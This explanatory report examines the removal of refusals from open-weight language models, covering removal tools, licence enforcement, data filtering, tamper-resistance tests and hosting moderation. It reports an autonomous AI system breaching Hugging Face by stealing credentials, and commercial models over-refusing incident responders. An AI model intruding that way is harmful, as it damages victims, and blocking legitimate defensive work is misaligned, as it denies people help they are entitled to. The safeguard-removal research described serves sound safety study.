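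Heretic has weakened the argument for small models, because anyone with an ordinary laptop can now alter one in minutes, but the argument still holds for large models. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, which a criminal group could easily afford but which would put off most curious teenagers. Once someone uploads the altered model, others can download it without paying that cost. A rule could therefore restrict mass distribution while leaving researchers free to alter models privately. Andy Arditi, whose research underlies the most common removal method, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about whether platforms should host the results.

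### The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. It got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company then used a log of more than 17,000 events to try to work out what the intruder had done.

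The security team first tried commercial models, including Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reconstructed in hours what would normally have taken days. The attacker's data and the stolen credentials did not have to leave the company.

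Supporters of open models have good reason to cite this case. Over-refusal delayed the victim of an attack when it urgently needed help, and a capable model running on its own machines solved the problem. But the team used GLM-5.2 as Z.ai released it, with its refusals intact, so the case is not evidence that defenders need models with their refusals removed. Hugging Face, which has an interest in open models because it hosts them, wrote that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial services. It advised defenders to prepare for an emergency by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Developers of closed models could also approve defenders in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, though this helps only victims that registered before the attack.

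The attacker was OpenAI's own AI, not an open model with its refusals removed. Hugging Face did not know what had powered the attacker when it published its account on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed it five days later, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

GLM-5.2 could help the investigators partly because it refuses few cybersecurity requests. For the same reason, an attacker would gain little from a version with its refusals removed. If Z.ai trained a future model to refuse such requests more firmly, both attackers and companies that needed to read their own logs would have more reason to look for an altered copy.

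## Can an original developer's licence stop others from removing refusals?

Some developers' licences forbid people from removing a model's refusals. Meta has included such a ban in the licences for some versions of Llama. In May 2026, the project behind the removal tool Heretic deleted its altered Llama models after receiving a legal notice on Meta's behalf. But such a ban might fail in court, especially against someone who got the model from a third party. People can also avoid it by choosing a model whose licence allows any change.

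### What the licences forbid

A licence can restrict how people alter a model or only how they use it. If Larkspur's licence banned only malware, a modifier could remove the refusals without breaching the licence. If it banned the removal of safeguards, removing the refusals would be a breach, even if nobody asked the altered model for anything harmful. The second kind of breach is much easier to detect. Meta confirms in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it can't see how people use a downloaded Llama model, but it can see an altered one on a public page.

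With Llama, the answer depends on the version. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lets people modify the model and share the result if they follow a separate acceptable use policy. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) forbids them to deliberately get around or remove the model's "usage restrictions or other safety measures", and to enable functions that Meta has disabled. Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2 contains the same clause. The earlier *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and *Llama 3.1 Acceptable Use Policy* don't, although they ban many of the same uses. Removing the refusals from Llama 3.1 therefore breaks no specific rule against doing so, but removing them from Llama 3.2 probably does.

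The clause doesn't mention refusals, so whether it covers them is somewhat open to argument. Meta could argue that it trained refusals into the model for safety. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) notes that the risks Meta wanted to reduce by training Llama 2 on human feedback match the categories in that model's acceptable use policy. Someone who modifies the model could answer that the Llama 4 policy lists things people must not "use Llama 4 to" do, and that the clause comes under a heading about violating the law or other people's rights. Altering a model at home arguably violates neither. The clause also forbids helping others to remove safety measures, which might cover the developer of a removal tool, but only if that developer has accepted Meta's terms.

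Anyone who shares an altered Llama 4 must include a copy of the licence agreement and display the words "Built with Llama". Following these rules makes the model easier for Meta to find. If someone breaches the agreement, Meta may terminate it, and that person must then delete the model.

Google's rule for its Gemma models is vaguer. The *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters". A filter is usually a separate program that screens a model's inputs or outputs, so the phrase may not cover refusal behaviour stored in the model's weights. The policy also bans deliberately making Gemma break the policy's other rules, so a user who gets an altered Gemma to write malware is in breach whether or not removing the refusals was.

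Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which incorporate this policy, go further than Meta's in passing restrictions on to later users. Anyone who shares a modified model must give recipients a copy of the terms, mark the changed files and make the use restrictions an "enforceable provision" of any agreement with the next user. The terms also cover new models trained on Gemma's outputs to imitate it. Google reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but this has little effect on a file on someone else's computer. These terms don't apply to Gemma 4, the newest generation, which Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

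Responsible AI licences, or RAILs, let people modify a model but forbid certain uses. Klyman includes two of them in a survey of 30 developers' policies: the BigScience RAIL licence for the language model BLOOM, and BigCode's OpenRAIL-M for the programming model StarCoder 2. Both restrict uses such as deception and harassment, not changes to the model, so a modifier may remove refusals. Anyone who passes on a modified version must impose the same restrictions on its recipients, who therefore still may not use it to harass people. It is unclear who would pay for a lawsuit to enforce either licence, since BigScience and BigCode are international research coalitions rather than companies.

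The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, written for ordinary software, let people use, change and share a work for any purpose if they keep certain notices. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, so people are allowed to remove these models' refusals. Apache 2.0 does require people to state that they changed the files, but anyone who forgot could add the notice later. Apache 2.0 is also irrevocable, so Google, which released Gemma 4 under it, couldn't withdraw permission to alter the model.

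| Licence | Does it forbid removing refusals? | What must pass to altered versions? | Who could enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 | Probably | A copy of Meta's agreement, including the policy | Meta, against anyone the agreement binds |
| Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 | No, only certain uses | A copy of Meta's agreement, including the policy | Meta, against anyone the agreement binds |
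| Gemma models before Gemma 4 | Unclear | The use restrictions, as an enforceable term | Google, or a modifier against the next recipient |
| RAIL licences | No, only certain uses | The use restrictions, as an enforceable term | The original licensor, or a modifier against the next recipient |
| MIT and Apache 2.0 | No | Copyright and licence notices | The copyright owner, over missing notices |

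Removing refusals doesn't cancel a licence's ban on harmful uses. Klyman distinguishes an acceptable use policy, which binds the user, from a model behaviour policy, which determines what the model will do. A modifier who removes Larkspur's refusals disables the model behaviour policy, but the acceptable use policy still applies on paper. Acceptable use policies vary a lot between developers. Klyman found 127 different restrictions across the 30 policies as they stood in April 2024. Twenty-six explicitly banned disinformation, but only seven mentioned weapons.

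### Does a company own its weights?

A developer who wants to enforce a licence can rely on copyright or contract. Copyright would be more useful because anyone who copies a protected work without permission infringes it, whether or not they agreed to anything. If copyright protected Larkspur's weights, the developer could give permission only to people who kept the refusals. It could then act against a modifier who removed them and everyone who copied the altered file.

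Copyright also gives the owner a quick way to get files taken down. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an owner can send a notice to a host, and a host that promptly removes the material avoids liability for it, so it has good reason to comply without waiting for a court ruling. A complaint about a broken contract doesn't give the host the same reason to comply.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a legal analysis, argues that developers probably have no such copyright. American law protects original expression by a human author. Larkspur's engineers chose its design and its training data, but an automated process set the eight billion numbers, and nobody picked any of them to express something. The cost of the training doesn't help, because effort can't substitute for originality under American copyright law. A developer could reply that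 people shaped the result through their choice of data and their feedback on the model's answers, and a court might agree. Meta's agreement grants a licence under its "intellectual property or other rights" in the Llama materials, without specifying which rights.

### Who has agreed to the terms?

If copyright doesn't protect the weights, a developer has to rely mainly on contract, which binds only people who have agreed to it. People can accept Meta's agreement by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the model. A click is easy to prove, particularly if the person had to log in first. Acceptance by use is harder to prove, because American courts generally ask whether the person had reasonable notice of the terms.

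Suppose Larkspur's developer copies Meta's approach. The modifier logs in, clicks to accept the licence and then removes the refusals, so the developer has a fairly good claim against the modifier. The redistributor downloads the altered model from the modifier's page, where the licence may or may not appear, and uploads a compressed copy without the licence file. The user installs that copy with a single command and never sees any terms. The developer's claim against the redistributor is doubtful, and its claim against the user is weaker still. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, developers will often have no valid contract with the people they want to sue.

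Google tries to close this gap by defining Gemma to include the model "regardless of the source that you obtained it from". But that definition can't bind someone who never agreed to Google's terms. Requiring each distributor to impose the restrictions on the next person is more promising, since it could create a chain of contracts. The chain breaks as soon as one distributor leaves the restrictions out. Google could then pursue that distributor, but it might have no claim against anyone further along. Even if the chain held, whoever removed the refusals might be the only one entitled to enforce the last contract, and they would have little reason to sue people for using the altered model.

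A rule called preemption could also make a valid contract unenforceable. In the United States, federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, including some contract claims, that amount to copyright claims under another name. If copyright doesn't protect weights, a court may see a contract that forbids copying them as an attempt to get around that. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* describes preemption as a growing obstacle for terms that restrict copying, and concludes that many use restrictions in responsible AI licences are probably unenforceable, though this is a prediction about what courts would do. A court might also uphold a promise not to remove refusals even if it rejected a ban on copying, because the two restrict different things.

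Winning a case might not achieve much either. Meta gives Llama away to most users, so it would struggle to show how much money it lost when someone altered a copy. It could ask for an order to delete the model, but under the agreement disputes go to courts in California, and the modifier may be a pseudonymous account holder in another country. Such an order would be much more effective against an American company that sells access to an altered Llama.

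Klyman warns that strict enforcement can also exclude researchers, and found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies. Meta invites researchers and public bodies to request permission for uses that its terms forbid, and considers each request separately. A researcher who needed a Llama model without refusals could ask for an exception, but Meta, whose model they wanted to test, would decide whether to grant it.

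### From the LLaMA leak to the Heretic notice

Meta has used copyright claims to restrict its models since 2023. It made the first version of LLaMA to help researchers, but someone leaked it on the forum 4chan a week after the announcement (The Verge, *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*). On 20 March 2023, a company acting for Meta asked GitHub to take down a repository that helped people download the model. The *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) stated that Meta owned the copyright or other exclusive rights in LLaMA, and that most or all of the repository's forks (copies made by other GitHub users) also infringed those rights. GitHub applied the request to the whole network of 403 repositories.

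This shows that one notice can remove many copies if the host accepts it. GitHub did not need a court ruling on whether LLaMA's weights were protected, and it could remove forks together because it records which repositories they came from. Compressed copies on Hugging Face are usually separate uploads from other accounts, so Meta might have to identify each one. Meta's legal position was also simpler in 2023, because it had given the public no permission to share LLaMA. Its later licences let anyone modify and share the models, so Meta would now have to show that a modifier had broken the terms.

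In May 2026 the Heretic project announced that a service provider representing Meta had emailed it a legal notice. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* and AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* summarise the announcement. The project said it had removed its Llama derivatives from every model repository it controlled. It sarcastically pointed out that Llama trailed 168 models from 23 competitors on a popular leaderboard and that Meta itself faced lawsuits over how it created Llama, and promised to help keep AI "controlled by those who have always known what is best for humanity".

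The Heretic Project then opened a mirror on Codeberg, a code-hosting site in Germany. It also put its official releases on a peer-to-peer network. Each release is only 200 to 300 kilobytes, far too small to contain a language model, so a copyright claim over Llama's weights would give Meta no obvious grounds for removing the tool itself. The mirror protects the tool's code, not the altered models. In a post about its infrastructure, the project wrote that its models were still concentrated on Hugging Face, although a few people had copied some to ModelScope in China.

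The notice does not appear to be public. Meta may have claimed copyright in the weights, a breach of the clause on safety measures, misuse of the Llama name or something else. It is unclear which versions of Llama were involved, which matters because the policies for Llama 3 and 3.1 do not contain the safety clause. It is also unclear whether Meta threatened to sue, or whether it contacted Hugging Face as well. The project complied, so the episode did not settle any of the legal questions about Meta's terms.

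There is also no good public evidence on whether other people's altered Llama models stayed online. Weidmann, Heretic's developer, told the Financial Times that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The Heretic project could delete only the models in its own accounts, so other people's altered Llama models would have stayed up unless Meta or the hosts took separate action.

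### When modifiers can switch models

Even if Meta could enforce its terms perfectly, modifiers could use other developers' models. Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release, which the model's Apache licence allowed. On 31 August 2026, Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, launched a paid model based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). Abliteration would be easy to find and sue, but Meta's terms don't cover a model that Z.ai made. About half of new refusal-removed repositories are already built on Chinese models, so Meta's terms can cover only part of the supply.

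Meta has since dropped these restrictions for one of its models. On 10 August 2026, about three months after the Heretic notice, it released the 30-billion-weight model Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). The licence has no clause on safety measures for Meta to enforce against someone who removes the model's refusals.

Developers have commercial reasons to choose permissive terms. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison welcomed the model's "clean" licence as an improvement on the "janky" Llama ones. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has long objected to Llama's terms, and in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* it called on Meta to change them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants American open models to be the best in the world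 and has called for removing the hurdles that hold them back, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). A restrictive licence can put off businesses that would have followed it, and someone determined to modify the model may ignore it.

A legal notice can still get the best-known altered versions of a model taken down, and it can make companies wary of selling access to one. How much this matters depends on what other models modifiers can use. If one open model were far better than the rest, losing the right to alter it would be a setback. Llama did not have that lead in May 2026, when 168 models were ahead of it, although some of those were closed and so of no use to modifiers. Switching would become harder only if all the developers of the best open models, including Chinese companies that compete with Meta for the same users, adopted similar bans and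 enforced them.

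## What can an original developer do before release to make refusal removal matter less?

A developer decides what a model learns and whether to publish its weights. Once the weights are published, other people can remove the model's refusals, and a licence will stop few of them. The most promising measure is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. A model that never learned how to make a nerve agent won't provide a recipe, even with its refusals removed. This approach works best for narrow fields such as virology. It does much less to prevent hacking, where the evidence that open models can do harm is strongest.

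### Why refusals are a weak safeguard

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that later training mostly brings out abilities the model already has, and that these abilities are very hard to remove. Teaching Larkspur to refuse questions about nerve agents therefore does not remove its knowledge of chemistry.

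*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b to comply with harmful requests before it published the model in August 2025. The copy's refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities. On a test of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. A copy without refusals, which OpenAI had also trained further in biology, scored higher than human experts.

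*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. The framework, which the AI safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, recommends that developers estimate this increase before they start training.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether a developer could keep a model from learning dangerous biology by filtering its training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the filter, they drew up a list of terms from papers on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The strictest version removed every document with at least two of these terms, or 8% to 9% of the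 total. A milder version used a small AI classifier to let harmless documents back in during the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The team then asked the models multiple-choice questions about biology harmless in itself but related to bioweapons. On the version that was hardest to answer by guessing, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge and common sense.

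Next, the team tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the team had removed. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (each step adjusts the weights once, after a batch of examples), more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards had been added after pretraining.

Ten thousand training steps is still not much work, since each attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. O'Brien and colleagues expect that finding suitable text would be harder than running the training, because the harmless documents and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. But, as with refusal removal, only one group would have to pay for this.

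Later experiments have made filtering look stronger in some respects. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better as the models got larger, which is encouraging because commercial models are larger still. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions.

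Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained a model to get worse at medical text while learning everything else. With one billion weights, a model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to reach the level of an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone.

Researchers now disagree about how long filtering lasts. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They found that the filtered model's apparent resistance could disappear under a different attack, so removing information doesn't guarantee slow relearning. Their tests were much shorter, at 293 steps, and the attacker still needed the biology text. Someone who only removed the refusals would still get a model that knew little about the subject. Filtering therefore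 seems more useful against people who download altered models than against a well-equipped group that retrains one.

### Where filtering fits

Filtering suits factual knowledge that comes from a small, recognisable set of documents. Developers of AI models for biology have adopted it, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out many viral proteins. Researchers have since improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by training it on the missing genomes, though nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done.

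A filter also has to be thorough. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an existing filter for hazardous material and roughly halved the text it took from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut in this way, and found no clear difference in biological ability. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". Casper and colleagues suggest that success may depend on the details of the filtering, which developers rarely publish. A developer may also not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

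Even a thorough filter can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models did well on the biology questions. Adding a second safeguard after training helped, but no combination they tried held up against an attacker who both supplied the passage and retrained the model. The danger may be limited, because anyone who can find the right passage can read it without a model. But experts search better than novices, and it is unclear how far a filtered model with a search tool would fall short of an unfiltered one.

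Filtering also does little to change a model's habits. Removing toxic text from the training data has not reliably made models less toxic or harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime don't depend on precise facts that a filter could remove. A filtered Larkspur with its refusals removed could give little information about viruses, but it could still write a scam email or encourage someone planning an attack.

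Hacking abilities are even harder to filter out. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, and give offensive and defensive cybersecurity as their example. A model that can find a software flaw to fix it already has much of what it needs to exploit it. A developer that removed everything that might help a hacker would also remove much of what programmers want from the model.

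*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) offers a possible compromise, which is to train a model so that its knowledge of a sensitive subject sits in a separate module that the developer can delete before publishing the weights. Trusted users could have the complete version. The experiments included modules for virology, nuclear physics and cybersecurity, and a model without its module resisted retraining about as well as one trained on filtered data. But the largest model tested had only five billion weights, and deleting a cybersecurity module doesn't remove the general programming skill that hackers also use.

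Filtering also gives developers more control over what people can find out. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, points out that the same techniques can suppress any information a developer or government dislikes. People who object to refusals on these grounds have a stronger case against filtering, because it is much harder to reverse. The objection is weaker for instructions on enhancing a virus than for politics or history, but someone still has to decide what to filter.

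### Making safeguards harder to undo

Researchers have also tried to make the safeguards that developers add after pretraining withstand hostile changes to the model. Some methods simulate attacks during training and teach the model to stay safe after them. Others try to disrupt what the model has learned about a dangerous subject so thoroughly that an attacker can't easily recover it. Unlike filtering, these methods don't require a developer to train a new model from scratch.

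Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers tested such methods, the best withstood only several hundred steps of harmful retraining, though their inventors had often reported that models withstood retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. One reason for the discrepancy is that each method prepared the model for only a narrow range of attacks. The more durable methods also tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

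Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common test, to make such claims easier to compare. They tested 21 open-weight models, five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and adjusted each attack to suit the model. Every model became far more willing to answer harmful requests while keeping most of its general ability. This is stronger evidence than a test run by a defence's own inventor, although the main comparison covered only models with up to eight billion weights.

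A defence that stopped the most popular removal tool would inconvenience hobbyists, at least until someone updated the tool. It would do less to stop people from downloading models that more skilled people had modified. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Developers should not yet treat tamper-resistant training as a reason to publish a model that would be dangerous without refusals.

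### Testing the model as a hostile modifier would leave it

Safeguards may not last, so a developer needs to know how dangerous the model would be without them. Testing how often the released version refuses doesn't measure that. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company therefore asked whether an attacker could train gpt-oss-120b to reach its "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI also asked whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

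Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They removed the refusals, then used OpenAI's training methods to make one copy as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

The biology copy improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. On OpenAI's tests, it beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. OpenAI had rated o3, a leading closed model, below High. The biology copy did slightly better than other open models overall. The hacking copy barely improved, and the original had never refused those tasks. Every model failed all five simulated network attacks unless the testers gave it hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in any of these fields, and the results contributed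 to the decision to publish it.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same hostile training. But they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve with more data or better tools. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although the non-profit SecureBio helped with some of the biology tests. The finding applies only to gpt-oss, and about a year later GLM-5.3 was writing working browser exploits in Anthropic's tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still calls it unclear how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour rigorously.

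Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used a similar approach for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, tests by four outside organisations and a study in which the models were trained to bring out their most dangerous capabilities. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well, because small increases add up from one release to the next.

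### Delaying or withholding the weights

Testing helps only if the developer will act on a bad result. The framework by Tse and colleagues sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a green-zone model's weights in full, provided the risk would remain acceptable even if someone uploaded an "uncensored" version. A yellow-zone model calls for a restricted or gradual release, for example through an API or to approved researchers. The developer suspends the release of a red-zone model.

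Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights was part of a staged release. Approved security partners tested the model first, then customers got access through an API, and the weights came last. Tse and colleagues say Z.ai waited until it had completed safety evaluations, though this is partly the company's own account because Z.ai employees helped write the framework. During such a delay, the developer can still change its plans and defenders can prepare. But Anthropic's tests later showed that the delay had not made GLM-5.3's safeguards durable.

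Some delays have other causes. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. The gap was almost as long as Z.ai's, but nothing in that account suggests that Moonshot was waiting for safety tests. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines had published Inkling's weights but would hold back those of the smaller Inkling-Small until after testing. The company had released the weights of both models by the end of July.

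None of these companies withheld its weights permanently. Withholding them would be the surest way to prevent others from removing a model's refusals, but it would also deprive researchers, hospitals and small companies of the model. Thinking Machines proposes that a developer choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports and reconsider as defences improve. For example, the developer could let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers.

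### Who has a reason to do this?

Few developers reported taking such precautions in 2025. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models released between January and October that year, one from each organisation. Six developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing its model under hostile retraining, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Developers may have done more than they reported. Thinking Machines and Z.ai have since described further measures, but these were still voluntary.

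Casper and colleagues think companies have weak incentives to develop robust safeguards. A developer pays for the filtering and testing, while much of the harm this prevents would have fallen on strangers. Removing too much from the training data may make the model do worse on the tests that customers use to compare products, and delaying the release of the weights may let a competitor publish first. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the US government should make safer open-weight models a national priority. Public money could pay for some of the safety work that the market doesn't reward.

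Modifiers have even less reason to restrict what a model knows, since people come to them for a model with fewer limits. And even if Larkspur's developer managed to filter hacking skills out of its next model, anyone who wanted a model with those skills could still download GLM-5.3.

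## What do hosting platforms forbid, and what else could they do?

Most people who want an altered copy of GLM-5.3 will get it from a hosting platform, which can delete a file the same day without going to court. Hugging Face bans models designed for hacking but has no explicit rule against removing refusals. It also enforces its rules unevenly, even the clearer ones on sexual deepfakes. The most promising further step is to treat the few most capable models more strictly, because their files are hard to disguise and slow to copy elsewhere. For a model like GLM-5.3, which has little protection against misuse even as released, stricter rules would have to cover the original as well as the altered versions.

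### What the rules forbid

Hugging Face's content policy restricts anything "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a page on ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. The policy also restricts content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* lists further bans, including on sexual content that involves minors or is made or shared without the consent of the person shown. None of these clauses mentions refusals. The hacking clause depends on what someone designed a model to do, and a general chat model with its refusals removed has no particular purpose.

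Another clause comes closer to forbidding these models. In the version that ConductAtlas captured in August 2026, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that a model could generate child sexual exploitation material or "pro-terror material" before they upload it. Removing refusals arguably raises that risk, since the two altered models in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark complied with 89% and 100% of requests. But ConductAtlas labels the clause as a duty of Australian users, so it may not bind uploaders elsewhere.

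The policy also lets Hugging Face moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances. ConductAtlas points out that this clause sets no criteria or process and doesn't require notice. Hugging Face could therefore start restricting models with their refusals removed without rewriting its policy. To enforce the policy, it can remove a file, disable access to it, or suspend or close the account.

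Hugging Face prefers to use these powers sparingly. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) calls consent a core value, but favours letting users and uploaders settle conflicts themselves, with the company "intervening only when necessary". When Hugging Face judges a model, it considers the model's origin, how its developers handle it and how people have used it, though it can rarely find out how people use a model they have downloaded. It also relies on users to report breaches, and its *Moderation* page explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This discussion makes the process transparent, but it also warns the uploader and may advertise the model.

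GitHub hosts removal tools and applications, while most of the models are hosted elsewhere. It bans projects that encourage or support the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. It judges each project in context, and may consider the project's settings, marketing, documentation, outside links and the help its maintainers give. This approach suits applications because their public notes usually reveal more about their purpose than a model's page does. A general removal tool such as Heretic wouldn't break the rule unless its developers promoted one of the three banned uses.

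Ollama and ModelScope have both carried models with their refusals removed, regardless of their terms. Ollama's registry includes Dolphin, the family of such models used in 30% of the applications that 10a Labs found. ModelScope, which belongs to Alibaba, had copies of many of the models that Lin and colleagues identified, although some of those may have been base models.

### Uneven enforcement

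Hugging Face blocked a text model because of its output as early as June 2022. A YouTuber had trained GPT-4chan on posts from a 4chan board notorious for racist abuse and published it on the platform. Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled downloads, but people kept sharing copies by torrent, a way of passing files directly between users' computers. The model underneath GPT-4chan never had refusals to remove, so a rule against removing safeguards would not have covered it.

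Later decisions were harder to predict. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company took down several models that could make China's president appear to sing, but left up models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden. A co-founder said one of the removed models had broken the platform's terms, which forbid impersonation without consent.

The same problem arose in October 2026, when Hugging Face removed the altered GLM-5.3 advertised in its title for offensive hacking. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 and another altered GLM-5.3, which users could download only after accepting conditions. The title alone can't explain the removal, because models with similar descriptions stayed up on other accounts. One GLM-5.3 derivative is advertised as "built for offensive cybersecurity",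 and its creators claim to have tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others. Uploaders who wanted to follow the rule would struggle to tell what it allows.

### Sexual deepfakes

The rule on sexual deepfakes is less open to interpretation, so it is a better test of enforcement. The tools involved are mostly image generators rather than language models with their refusals removed. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) examined the public records of thousands of model variants on Hugging Face and Civitai, another platform for sharing models, and found a large rise in variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people.

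In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user had uploaded more than a dozen tools for making fake nude images of prominent people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. Each tool was a small file that adjusts an image model to reproduce a real person's likeness. The file names showed that the uploader intended them for a model used mainly to make pornography, and finding them required no technical analysis.

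Hugging Face had known about the problem for a year. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, reporters sent the company links to similar models in July 2025. It removed some but did not ban the prolific uploaders, who still had many others online. By June 2026, most of those accounts still existed, with some or all of their content gone. This suggests the company was mostly responding to links from journalists rather than looking for similar files itself.

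For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), a report for AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin studied Spaces, small applications on Hugging Face that let anyone run a model in a web browser without installing it. On 25 June 2026 they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks, then used GLM-5.2 to analyse the source code of those that produced images or video. Of these, only 3% checked their outputs for forbidden content, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture.

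They also tested nine models behind highly ranked image-editing Spaces. Seven undressed a clothed person in an AI-generated picture after a single plain request. Moon (2026), in *Hugging Face Reportedly Plagued With AI Models Generating Adult Deepfakes*, says the majority of the platform's models do this, but the test covered only nine of about 2.9 million.

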